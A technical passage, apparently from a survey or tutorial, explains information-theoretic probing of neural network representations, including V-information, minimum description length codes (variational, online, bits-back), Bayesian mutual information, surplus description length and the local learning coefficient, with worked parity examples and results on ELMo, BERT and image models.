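V-information is an average over all cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a version for a single case, pointwise V-information:

PVI(r → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[r](y)

Here *g* is the best decoder in V without activations and *g′* is the best one with them. The score is the number of bits the activations save on this particular label. Suppose an eighth of all words are adjectives. Labeling a word as an adjective then takes 3 bits without activations. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the label needs only 0.15 bits and the score is 2.85. If the probe gives it 0.1, the label needs 3.32 bits and the score is −0.32. A single score can therefore be negative, although the average over the whole distribution can't.

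The paper uses these scores to find the hard examples in a dataset. Its inputs are text rather than activations, and its decoders are fine-tuned versions of BERT. On three datasets, the examples that BERT got right scored between 2.45 and 3.03 bits higher on average than those it got wrong. Some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabeled. The sentence "Cynthia chewed", which a dataset of grammatical judgments labels as unacceptable, scored very low, at −3.5 bits.

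An auditor could use the same method to find the inputs on which a concept is hard to read from a model's activations. But an example's score depends on the distribution it is drawn from. The review "That was great!" could score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews. The average score of a subset is also not that subset's V-information, because the decoders were optimized for the whole dataset.

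### Grading the features of an image classifier

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) used V-information to measure how much of a network's computation a feature needs. They extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and its value *z* for an image measures how strongly the image activates that direction.

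For each feature, they computed the V-information that each of the network's *n* layers has about *z*, using the linear bell-curve decoders described earlier. The complexity score is 1 minus the average:

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(R_ℓ → z)

where R_ℓ stands for the activations of layer ℓ. Since the features have a variance of about 1, V-information is roughly R². A feature that linear regression could recover perfectly from every layer would score 0. With four layers and R² values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the score would be 0.55.

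Simple features included colors, lines, grass, sky and, less obviously, watermarks. Whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. More complex features tended to become readable later in training (the correlation was close to 0.5), and they mattered less to the network's decisions. During training, the most important 1% of features became simpler; that is, they became readable from earlier layers.

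The score assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy for a linear decoder to read as it can. If a layer holds the feature in a nonlinear form that a later layer converts to a linear one, the score overstates the feature's complexity. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption clearly fails early in training, which weakens the finding that important features become simpler. It is safer to read the score as measuring how late this network makes a feature linearly decodable than how hard the feature is to compute from an image.

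*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) similarly tracks how a language model uses its context across layers. It plots only the negative conditional V-entropy, which is enough to compare layers because H_V(Y) is the same for every layer.

### Who chooses V?

V-information makes the assumption about decoder capacity explicit but still depends on it. For representation A, V-information is 0 bits when V is the set of linear probes. If V instead contains every decoder that computes the parity of some set of positions and bases its probabilities on the result, the same 20 bits have 1 bit of V-information about the label. The definition does not determine which of these values measures the degree to which A encodes the label.

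Xu and colleagues consider explicit assumptions an advantage, and Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a concept. They deliberately don't recommend a family. But an explicit assumption can still be wrong. Xu and colleagues examined methods that train a representation to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. On three datasets, the methods worked well against the family used in training but failed against others.

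In many practical questions, the observer determines which decoders V should contain. If a company monitors its model with a linear classifier on one layer, linear V-information at that layer measures how much information the classifier can extract about a concept. If an attacker might extract private data, V should contain every decoder the attacker could plausibly train.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, take this approach to product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. To test whether sellers' descriptions had adapted to AI shopping agents, they defined separate predictive families for machines and for people. For the machine side, they had GPT-5-mini select products, then trained versions of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict those selections with and without the listing's text. After the release of ChatGPT, the text's V-information about the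 selections rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information that people could use, which is compatible with the machine result because the two concern different observers.

This reply works less well when the question is just whether a network encodes a concept, since no outside observer is involved. One option is to choose V from the network's own architecture. Researchers face a similar choice when they intervene on a network, because they must restrict the alignment maps that pair its activations with the variables of a hypothesized algorithm.

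Even when V is well chosen, V-information doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right decoder within it. The family of parities has about a million members, one for each set of positions. A would score the same 1 bit if V contained only the correct parity and the fixed guesses that optional ignorance requires. V-information depends on the best decoder's predictions and includes no penalty for picking that decoder out of a million.

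## Minimum description length probing: charging for the decoder

One way to fix V-information's omission is to count the bits needed to describe the decoder as well as those needed to send the labels. This applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) summarizes the principle as the claim that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. That description must include both the model and everything the model fails to predict.

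Voita and Titov apply the principle to probes by imagining two people, Alice and Bob. Both have a network's activations for *n* inputs. Alice also has the *n* concept labels and must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can save bits by using a probe that predicts the labels from the activations, but Bob needs the same probe to decode her message, so the message must also convey the probe, directly or indirectly. The total number of bits is the code length, or description length. The shorter it is, the better the activations encode the concept.

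The usual baseline is the uniform code, which ignores the activations and takes n·log₂ K bits to send n labels with K possible values each. The compression is the length of this code divided by the length of Alice's.

### The two-part code

In a two-part code, Alice first describes a decoder *f* and then sends the labels with its help:

L = L(f) + Σ −log₂ f[rᵢ](yᵢ)

The second term is the decoder's cross-entropy, summed over the dataset. On average it is at least n·H(Y | R), so mutual information still limits how short the message can be. The first term is new, and it means a complicated decoder is worth using only if it saves more bits on the labels than are needed to describe it.

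In the parity example, Alice and Bob could agree in advance that her decoder will either read one coordinate or take the parity of some subset of the 20 raw bits. The first bit of her message indicates which. The rest depends on the representation:

- **Representation A** (the raw bits) needs 20 more bits to name the subset, one for each position. The decoder then predicts every label with certainty, so the labels cost nothing and the message takes about 20 bits.
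- **Representation B** (the noisy copy) has only one coordinate, so there is almost nothing to describe. But the 10% error rate leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty per label, which is about 469 bits for the 1,000 labels.
- **Representation C** (the raw bits plus the label) needs 5 bits to pick one of 21 coordinates, and the labels then cost nothing. The message takes under 10 bits.

When V contains the parities, A and C both have 1 bit of V-information per label. Their code lengths differ because specifying a parity takes more bits than specifying a coordinate.

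If Alice and Bob had agreed to use only linear probes, which gain nothing from A, the labels would take about 1,000 bits. Chance patterns in the 1,000 cases might save Alice about 15 bits, but describing the weights would take more bits than that. Code length therefore still depends on which decoders Alice and Bob allow.

Real probes also have no short description. Voita and Titov's main probe takes ELMo's 1,024-coordinate activations as input and has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which gives it about 2 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, describing it would take about 66 million bits, more than 12 times the 5.2 million bits of the uniform code for the Penn Treebank training set.

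Alice can send the weights in fewer bits if she and Bob agree on a prior, a probability distribution α over the weights, and she gives likely weights short codewords. Sending *m* weights, each rounded to a precision ε, then takes −log₂(α(θ)·εᵐ) bits, where θ is the vector of weights. Coarser rounding saves bits but can make the predictions worse. The best precision differs from weight to weight, since some weights hardly affect the output.

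### The variational code

The variational code gives each weight its own precision. Instead of a single value for each weight, training produces a distribution β over the weights, typically a bell curve for each one, which is wide if the exact value matters little. The code length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E[Σ −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | rᵢ)]

where the expectation is over weights θ drawn from β. The second term is the expected cost of the labels, and the first is the cost of the probe. That the probe should cost only the KL divergence between β and the prior is surprising, since Alice has to send actual weights. The justification is called the bits-back argument:

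1. Alice draws weights θ from β. She needs random bits to do this, and instead of flipping coins she uses the bits of some other message that she wants to send Bob anyway. The draw uses up −log₂(β(θ)·εᵐ) of them.
2. She sends θ using the prior, which takes −log₂(α(θ)·εᵐ) bits, and then sends the labels.
3. Bob decodes the labels. He now has everything Alice had, so he can repeat her training and obtain β himself. From β and θ he works out which bits Alice used for the draw, and so he gets that part of the other message free.
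4. The net cost of the probe is the bits sent minus the bits recovered, or log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)). The precision ε cancels out, and the average over draws from β is KL(β ‖ α).

Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that must be close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.01, takes 6.6 bits to describe. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, it takes 1.2 bits. A weight that has no effect on the predictions can keep the prior as its distribution, which takes 0 bits. A probe with 2 million weights can therefore have a short description if few of them affect the predictions.

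Training minimizes the total code length by gradient descent. Voita and Titov use a prior from *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017) that favors removing whole neurons, so training also prunes the probe. The size of the pruned probe is a second indication of its complexity.

### The online code

With the online code, Alice never describes the probe. She and Bob agree in advance on its architecture, its training procedure and the random seed, and they divide the labels into blocks. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks, she encodes the third, and so on:

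L_online = t₁·log₂ K + Σₛ −log₂ p_θₛ(labels tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁ | their activations)

where θₛ are the weights of the probe after training on the first tₛ labels. Voita and Titov's first block holds only 0.1% of the labels, and each later block roughly doubles the number sent so far. For the last block, a probe that has seen half the labels encodes the other half.

A small example with an activation like B's, a single bit that usually matches the label, shows the arithmetic. The probe has one parameter, the probability of a match. Grünwald and Roos suggest estimating such a probability as (matches + ½) / (cases + 1). The raw frequency would be 1 after a run of matches, and the first mismatch would then take infinitely many bits. Suppose that there are 16 labels and only the sixth is a mismatch:

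| Labels | Earlier matches | Probability of a match | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none | uniform code | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 of 2 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 5–8 | 4 of 4 | 0.90 | 3.78 |
| 9–16 | 7 of 8 | 0.83 | 2.10 |

The total is 8.4 bits, against 16 for the uniform code. The third block is expensive because the mismatch alone takes 3.3 bits.

Alice never sends the probe, but the total still accounts for it, because a probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, and their labels then take more bits to send. For representation A, suppose that Alice and Bob retrain after every label, and that their learner gives equal weight to all the parities consistent with the labels so far. If a new case is linearly independent of the earlier ones, half of the remaining parities predict 0 and half predict 1, so the label takes 1 bit. Otherwise the earlier labels already determine the new one,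 and it takes no bits. Strings of 20 bits can supply only 20 independent cases, so the whole code takes 20 bits, the same number needed to name the subset in the two-part code.

### Parts of speech in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and on the control task, in which every distinct word has a fixed random tag. They started with a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors, which do not depend on the sentence. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random tags:

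| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take a much longer code. The accuracy is higher because a word completely determines its random tag but only partly determines its real one, since a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb. The code is longer because the probe has to memorize a separate random tag for every word, whereas similar words tend to have similar real tags.

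The pruned probes show the same difference. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, training kept these:

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 and 49 | 214 and 137 |
| 1 | 55 and 35 | 272 and 260 |
| 2 | 75 and 41 | 308 and 481 |

Hewitt and Liang had to search for a probe small enough to distinguish the linguistic task from the control task, whereas here training determines the probe's size.

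Code length and selectivity also rank the layers differently. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more selective on layer 2 than on layer 1, but the code for the real tags is about 18 kilobits shorter at layer 1. The random tags take more bits to encode with each layer as the word becomes harder to identify, which raises selectivity but doesn't affect the code for the real tags.

These results are stable across probe sizes and random seeds. Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with 10 probes that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, the random tags gave higher accuracy than the real tags with eight of the 10 probes, but a longer code with all 10. For the real tags, the variational code stayed between 159 and 163 kilobits at layer 0, between 82 and 85 at layer 1 and between 99 and 103 at layer 2. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter code than layer 2 with all five random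 seeds, although its accuracy was higher with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%).

The codes for the random tags were less stable, ranging from 468 to 648 kilobits at layer 1. All 10 probes were nonlinear networks of the same general kind, so the experiment shows only that the width of such a probe hardly matters for real tags. This is a much weaker result than independence from the choice of decoder. In the parity example, restricting the decoders to linear probes makes A's code fifty times as long.

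A code shorter than the uniform one does not show that the activations encode anything linguistic. Even the random tags compress about 19-fold at layer 0, because each word always gets the same tag. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) shows that labels drawn afresh for every case do not compress at all. There are Kⁿ possible sequences of labels, but fewer than 2ᴸ messages shorter than L bits. So any code Alice and Bob agree on can save more than 10 bits on fewer than one sequence in 1,000.

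### Networks with random weights

A second test compares trained layers with random ones. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. They probed both versions on seven tasks: part of speech, phrase types (such as noun phrase), grammatical dependencies, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) and semantic relations between nouns. These are the code lengths in kilobits for the word vectors and for layer 1 of each network, with the online code first and the variational code second:

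| Task | Word vectors | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 / 483 | 294 / 273 | 192 / 209 |
| Phrase types | 1,149 / 1,181 | 1,081 / 877 | 570 / 603 |
| Dependencies | 175 / 158 | 106 / 103 | 74 / 80 |
| Named entities | 40 / 40 | 35 / 34 | 27 / 27 |
| Semantic roles | 381 / 411 | 365 / 306 | 212 / 228 |
| Coreference | 60 / 57 | 65 / 55 | 51 / 50 |
| Noun relations | 15.9 / 11.5 | 11.8 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 8.0 |

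The trained layer has the shortest code for every task. For part of speech, the trained and random networks differ in accuracy by only 2.1 points (97.8% against 95.7%), but the random layer's online code is 50% longer. Mutual information would be the same for both networks if each gives different inputs different activations.

The random layer still does better than the word vectors on most tasks, because random weights also mix in information about neighboring words. Voita and Titov conclude that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. At layer 1, the online code's compression figures support this on all seven tasks. The variational code's figures do not support it for dependencies or for part of speech, where compression rises from 23.4 with word vectors to 41.4 with the random layer and 54.0 with the trained one. For coreference at layer 2, the variational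 code is slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54 kilobits against 57), while the online code is clearly shorter for the trained network (55 against 65).

### Data cost and model cost

A code length has two parts. The data part is the number of bits needed to send the labels once Bob has the finished probe, and the model part is the rest. In the variational code, these are the two terms of the formula. In the online code, Voita and Titov take the data part to be the cross-entropy of the final probe, trained on all the labels, and subtract it from the total to get the model part. In the 16-label example, the final probe gives a match a probability of 0.91, so the data part is 5.5 bits and the model part is the remaining 2.9.

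The split between data and model shows why two representations differ in code length. ELMo's word vectors have a long data part, because the word alone leaves the tag uncertain. The model part is several times longer for the random tags than for the real ones. In the parity example, B's code length is nearly all data and A's is all model.

If the data part of the code length is measured on labels the final probe has already seen, a large probe can memorize them. With labels drawn at random for each example, it could bring the data part close to zero, and nearly the whole code length would be attributed to the model even though the probe had learned nothing general. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the final model's loss on new data from the total code length. When the labels are random, the final model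 does no better than chance on new data, so the difference is close to zero. The paper uses this difference to study fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, particularly whether it teaches a new ability or brings out one the model already had. Bringing out an existing ability should take less information from the training data.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) likewise use the area under the loss curve above the final loss to estimate how much structure a model has absorbed from its training data. They consider this a simple heuristic and also propose a more rigorous measure, the sum of the KL divergences between a teacher model and a student model.

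### Why agreement between the codes matters

Each code gives only an upper bound on the shortest description. A long code can mean that the label is hard to extract or that the code is wasteful. The variational code wastes bits if the distribution β fits poorly, and the online code wastes them if the probe learns badly from small samples. These faults are largely unrelated, so if the two codes have similar lengths, waste is less likely to explain a long code. In the part-of-speech experiment, the online code was longer in all six comparisons, but only by 6% to 17%.

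In the variational code, the model codelength measures how much of the probe matters. In the online code, it measures how many examples the probe needs. Voita and Titov argue that both reflect the strength of the regularity connecting the activations with the labels, and the agreement between the two codes also supports this interpretation. Hewitt and Liang shrank the probe to separate real from random tasks, while other researchers reduced its training data. On this view, they were all adjusting the same thing by hand.

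Blier and Ollivier had found the opposite with image classifiers. They computed how many kilobits it takes to send the labels of two standard datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, to someone who has the images:

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Online | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The variational code was more than five times as long as the online code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10, even though variational training directly minimizes code length. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and not very accurate. This code alone would make the labels seem much harder to predict from the images than they are.

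Blier and Ollivier could not fully explain the gap. The optimization may have been imperfect, or independent bell curves may poorly describe which weights fit the data. They doubted that the prior caused the gap, because several bell-curve priors gave similar results. The codes provably agree for large datasets when the model is simple enough for the data to identify its parameters and contains the true distribution, but deep networks usually satisfy neither condition.

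Voita and Titov suggest that the gap came from the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used, and their own method does use a different prior. The tasks also differ, since Blier and Ollivier's networks had to learn to recognize objects from pixels, whereas a probe starts from a trained network's activations. No experiment here has separated these explanations. The agreement on ELMo is therefore evidence about small probes on language tasks, and the codes may disagree elsewhere. Researchers can check for disagreement by computing both.

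### The method in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use the online code, which only requires training an ordinary probe repeatedly. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to measure how well models of word formation encode features of speech sounds. Languages have different numbers of sounds and the datasets differ in size, so the paper reports compression instead of raw code length.

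In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) define a model as biased at a given layer if gender compresses significantly better there than in a randomly initialized network of the same architecture. They probed BERT, RoBERTa and JINA Embeddings, a model popular for document search, on 396,347 biographies labeled with the subject's gender. In all the models, compression fell below that of the random network, then rose to its highest level at the final layer. Debiasing methods sometimes reduced bias in the models' outputs while making gender easier to extract from their activations. But under this definition, a model can count as biased even if it doesn't use gender to make decisions.

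A probe can also take inputs other than activations. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) test explanations that score how much each word of a prompt contributed to a model's answer. Their probe takes the five highest scores and predicts whether the model took its answer from the prompt or from memory. They report the online code length in bits per case alongside mutual information, because mutual information estimates don't penalize complexity and are prone to overfitting. The two measures gave similar results.

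In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) applied online codes to Chronos-Bolt, a time-series forecasting model. They gave it pure sine waves of 2 to 250 Hz and probed it for which of two frequency bands each wave belonged to. In the four main blocks of the model's decoder, the probes' codes were close to 100% shorter than the uniform code. The saving was smaller at the output layer, especially for low frequencies. With random labels, the codes were longer than the uniform code, which they take as confirmation that the probe is selective. But they drew those labels independently for each case, so this control is as weak as shuffling the labels. Giving each frequency a fixed random label would have properly tested whether the probe is selective.

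Although the frequency band could be read almost perfectly from the model's activations, the model's forecasts were much worse than one might expect from the codes. When it continued the waves, it reproduced their frequency reliably only up to about 25 Hz, and its output collapsed above 130 Hz.

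## What a code length depends on: prior, learner and number of labels

Before Alice sends any labels, she and Bob have to agree on a prior over the probe's weights for the variational code, or a training procedure for the online code, and on a fixed number of labels for either. Changing any of these can change which representation has the shorter code, even though Voita and Titov's results suggest that description length removes the need to choose a probe, since training determines how much of a large probe is used.

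### The prior

In a two-part code, a decoder with prior probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to describe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that the results therefore always depend on the prior. Even with linear probes, a researcher can "hack" the prior to favor certain probes, whether or not they are intuitively simple.

In the parity example, Alice and Bob gave all subsets of the 20 bits equal probability, so naming one took 20 bits. Suppose they instead give half of the probability to the subset containing positions 3, 7 and 12. If those positions determine the labels, A's code falls from about 20 bits to 1. C also contains the raw bits, so its code falls to 1 bit, and the difference between A and C disappears.

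Nobody could choose that prior without already knowing the answer, and no prior can favor most decoders at once. A prior that looks neutral is a bigger risk, because its width can change the code length substantially. In the earlier example, a weight that had to be close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.01, took 6.6 bits under a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 1. It takes 9.3 bits if the prior's standard deviation is 10, and 75 bits if it is 0.1.

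### Letting the labels choose the prior

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use the labels to choose between priors. They treat a probe's architecture and the prior over its weights as one package, P. They score it by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that it gives to the observed labels before any training:

p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

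The integral averages over all settings θ of the weights, in proportion to their prior probability. The evidence is low if the probes in P are too simple, because none of them fits the labels. It is also low if they are too flexible, because they can fit many other labelings and only a small share of the prior probability goes to weights that fit this one. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a code length. For A, only one of the 2²⁰ parities fits all the labels, so if P gives every parity the same prior probability, the evidence is 2⁻²⁰ and the code length is again 20 bits. The variational code gives an upper bound on this length.

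Immer and colleagues considered linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. The width of the prior corresponds to the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They scored each representation by the highest evidence it reached with any combination of architecture and weight decay, so two representations may be scored with different probes.

They tested this on 28 tasks, four about whole English sentences and the rest about words and grammatical relations in six languages. The best probe varied with the task and the representation. It was usually nonlinear for words and grammatical relations, but linear for two of the sentence tasks. BERT scored higher than fastText for grammatical relations in every language and for grammatical case in every language except Turkish. FastText scored higher for tense, and for all the word-level tasks in Turkish.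 Even linear probes could overfit. With too little weight decay, a linear probe for German parts of speech did clearly better on its training data than on new words, and its evidence was lower.

In Immer and colleagues' experiments, random representations never beat trained ones, which they count as a success because some earlier methods had failed this test. But their random representation is fresh noise for every word, so it contains no information. Voita and Titov's network with random weights was a harder test because its activations retain much of the information in the sentence.

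The researcher has to choose the family of packages, and the method doesn't count the bits needed to specify the best one. The score would therefore be meaningless if the family were large enough. If some P put all its prior probability on the correct parity, A would have an evidence of 1 and a code length of zero. V-information also becomes meaningless when its family of predictors is too large.

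A code can account for the choice among *K* probes. If Alice and Bob average the probes' predictions, weighting each probe by how well it has done so far, the message is at most log₂ *K* bits longer than with the best probe alone. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, found that this averaging gives long codes, because the best probe tends to be a simple one early on and a larger one as labels accumulate. Their online code can therefore switch between probes after any label. Under simplifying assumptions, the extra length this adds grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

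They applied it to image networks on 19 datasets, using probes that ranged from linear to seven hidden layers. Among 12 networks, a large one trained to fill in missing parts of images ranked third with linear probes and first with deeper ones, though the differences among the top networks were not statistically significant. With switching, it ranked third because the deeper probes' advantage had to make up for their worse early predictions. Switching gives a single ranking, whereas accuracy gives several, but that ranking still depends on which probes are included.

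### Information for a learner with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make both the prior and the amount of data part of the definition. They imagine a learner that starts with a prior and has seen a set d_N of *N* labeled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the number of bits per new label that the activations save this learner:

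I(R → Y | d_N) = H(Y | d_N) − H(Y | R, d_N)

Each term is a cross-entropy based on the learner's predictions, which may be wrong, so the result can be negative. Suppose the label and the activation are independent fair coin flips, but the learner's prior gives a ⅔ chance that they match. A label takes 1 bit to encode without the activation and ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.085 bits with it, so the information is −0.085 bits.

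As with V-information, processing can add information. For example, a learner might give equal weight to all parities of the coordinates it receives. After 10 independent examples of A, it can predict a new label only if the new string is a combination of those 10, which has probability 2¹⁰/2²⁰, so it has about 0.001 bits of information. If a network first computes the parity and passes on only that bit, the same learner has almost 1 bit after 10 examples. With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information if the prior allows for the true distribution, and otherwise to V-information.

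Pimentel and Cotterell measured Bayesian mutual information for part of speech and grammatical relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using training sets that ranged from one example to all the data available for a language. For grammatical relations in English, BERT and two related models had negative information when data was scarce, because the probes overfitted the models' high-dimensional activations, while fastText's information was positive. With more English data, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, gave the most information. Pimentel and Cotterell used the single most probable setting of the probe's weights instead of averaging over all possible settings, so their plots are close to an ordinary probe's learning curves.

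### The number of labels

Whitney and colleagues compare the existing measures using a loss-data curve, which plots L(n), the average loss on new data of a probe trained on *n* labels. Validation loss is the height of the curve at the chosen *n*. Mutual information depends on the height the curve approaches as *n* grows without limit, if the probe can represent the true probabilities. The online code length is the area under the curve from zero to *n*.

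Representations A and B have very different curves. B's is flat at 0.47 bits, if the learner knows the error rate from the start. A's stays near 1 bit until the learner has seen almost 20 independent cases, then drops to zero. The code lengths, in bits, are therefore:

| Labels | A: raw bits | B: noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 19 | 9.4 |
| 43 | 20 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 469 |

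B has the shorter code up to about 43 labels, and A has the shorter code beyond that. The ranking by validation loss reverses earlier, at about 20 labels, while A ranks first by mutual information regardless of the number of labels. A had the shorter code in the previous section only because the example had 1,000 labels.

Whitney and colleagues found similar reversals on real data. They compared three representations of MNIST's handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10's photographs, and the activations of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. They also compared ELMo's layers on part of speech. These are the code lengths in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

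| Representation | Few labels | Many labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: photograph network | 123 | 2,165 |
| MNIST: pixels | 147 | 5,002 |
| MNIST: autoencoder | 94 | 4,898 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 885 | 92,403 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 |

On MNIST, the autoencoder had the shortest code with 60 labels, but with 31,936 its code was more than twice as long as the photograph network's. Of the ELMo representations compared, the word vectors had the shortest code with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838.

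### Setting a tolerance

To remove the dependence on dataset size, Whitney and colleagues have the researcher specify a loss ε that counts as solving the task. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels with which the probe's average loss reaches ε. Surplus description length is the area between the curve and ε:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

Once the curve falls below ε, more labels add nothing to the surplus. If the data runs out first, the method gives only a lower bound, as it did for all three ELMo layers on 461 labels with ε set to 0.1 nats. On the full dataset, layer 1 needed about 238,000 labels to reach ε and had a surplus of 2,765 nats, while layer 2 needed about 475,000 and had a surplus of 7,070. Layer 0 never reached ε.

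Both measures still depend on ε. In the parity example, when ε is 0.5 bits, B solves the task immediately and A needs 20 labels. When ε is 0.1 bits, A needs 23 labels and B never succeeds. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. In applications, the required performance determines ε, but there is no required performance when the question is whether a network encodes a concept.

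Pimentel and Cotterell object that description length and surplus description length both grow without limit as data accumulates, whereas Bayesian mutual information converges. Description length grows without limit whenever the activations leave some uncertainty about the label. Surplus description length does too when ε is the lowest achievable loss and the probe has continuous weights, because each new label refines the weights a little further. If ε is higher, the probe reaches a loss of ε after finitely many labels, so the surplus is finite.

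### The learner

The online code is short when the training procedure finds a good probe quickly. For A, a learner that uses Gaussian elimination gives a code of about 20 bits. If Alice and Bob instead train a neural network that could represent the parity, but training doesn't find the right weights within 1,000 labels, their code will take about 1,000 bits, even though the representation is the same. A two-part code would avoid this problem if Alice already knew the right decoder, because she would only need to describe it.

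The way a probe is trained affects the code length. Li and colleagues update their probes continually, replaying earlier examples, whereas Voita and Titov retrain theirs for each block. Li and colleagues report that continual updating produces shorter codes, and they acknowledge that the final code length depends heavily on the training algorithm. Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that all the measures on their curve, including their own, depend on the algorithm and its settings.

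One response is to include the learner's resources in the definition. Finzi and colleagues choose the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total code for each computing budget, so the amount of structure in a dataset depends on the budget. They also compare two ways of estimating how much a trained network has learned. The area under the loss curve usually gives a larger figure than the code based on a teacher and a student, but the two often rank datasets similarly. A ranking may therefore be more reliable than the number of bits, at least when the learners are similar.

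### Why parameter counts give the wrong cost

Counting a probe's parameters would avoid the dependence on training, and there is a standard formula for simple statistical models. With *n* labels, the data determines each parameter to a precision of roughly 1/√n, so describing it takes about ½ log₂ *n* bits. A model with *d* parameters therefore takes about (d/2) log₂ *n* bits. For Voita and Titov's probe, with about 2 million weights and 950,028 labels, the formula gives about 20 million bits. By contrast, their variational code for ELMo's first layer took 85,000 bits to encode both the probe and the labels.

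The formula fails because it assumes that every change in the weights changes the predictions. Neural networks are singular, meaning that many different weights give the same predictions. For example, if a hidden unit has no effect on the output, its incoming weights can take any value, so they should add nothing to the code length.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses volume instead of a parameter count. The code length of a solution is −log₂ of the fraction of all possible weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. Suppose there are two weights and the excess loss is w₁² + w₂². The acceptable settings form a disk whose area is proportional to ε, so making ε four times smaller adds 2 bits. If the excess loss is just w₁², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and the same change adds 1 bit.

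In general, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. It equals d/2 in ordinary models and can be much smaller in singular ones. Urdshals and colleagues prove that if the model can represent the true distribution, some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by about λ log₂ *n* bits. This code gives short descriptions to predictions that many weights produce. The architecture therefore supplies the prior, so nobody has to choose one by hand, but the code length still depends on the architecture.

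One experiment tested whether λ predicts how far a network can be compressed, using whole language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At various points in training, the researchers rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. This number rose linearly with the estimated λ over a large range of training (R² of at least 0.98).

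This result is weaker evidence than the fit suggests. Both quantities generally rise during training, so they could be correlated without one explaining the other. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the quantity Urdshals and colleagues fitted. They consider their estimates of λ unrealistic, because the values are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. They compare estimates only within a single model, because the values depend on the settings of the estimation method. The experiments did not include probes.

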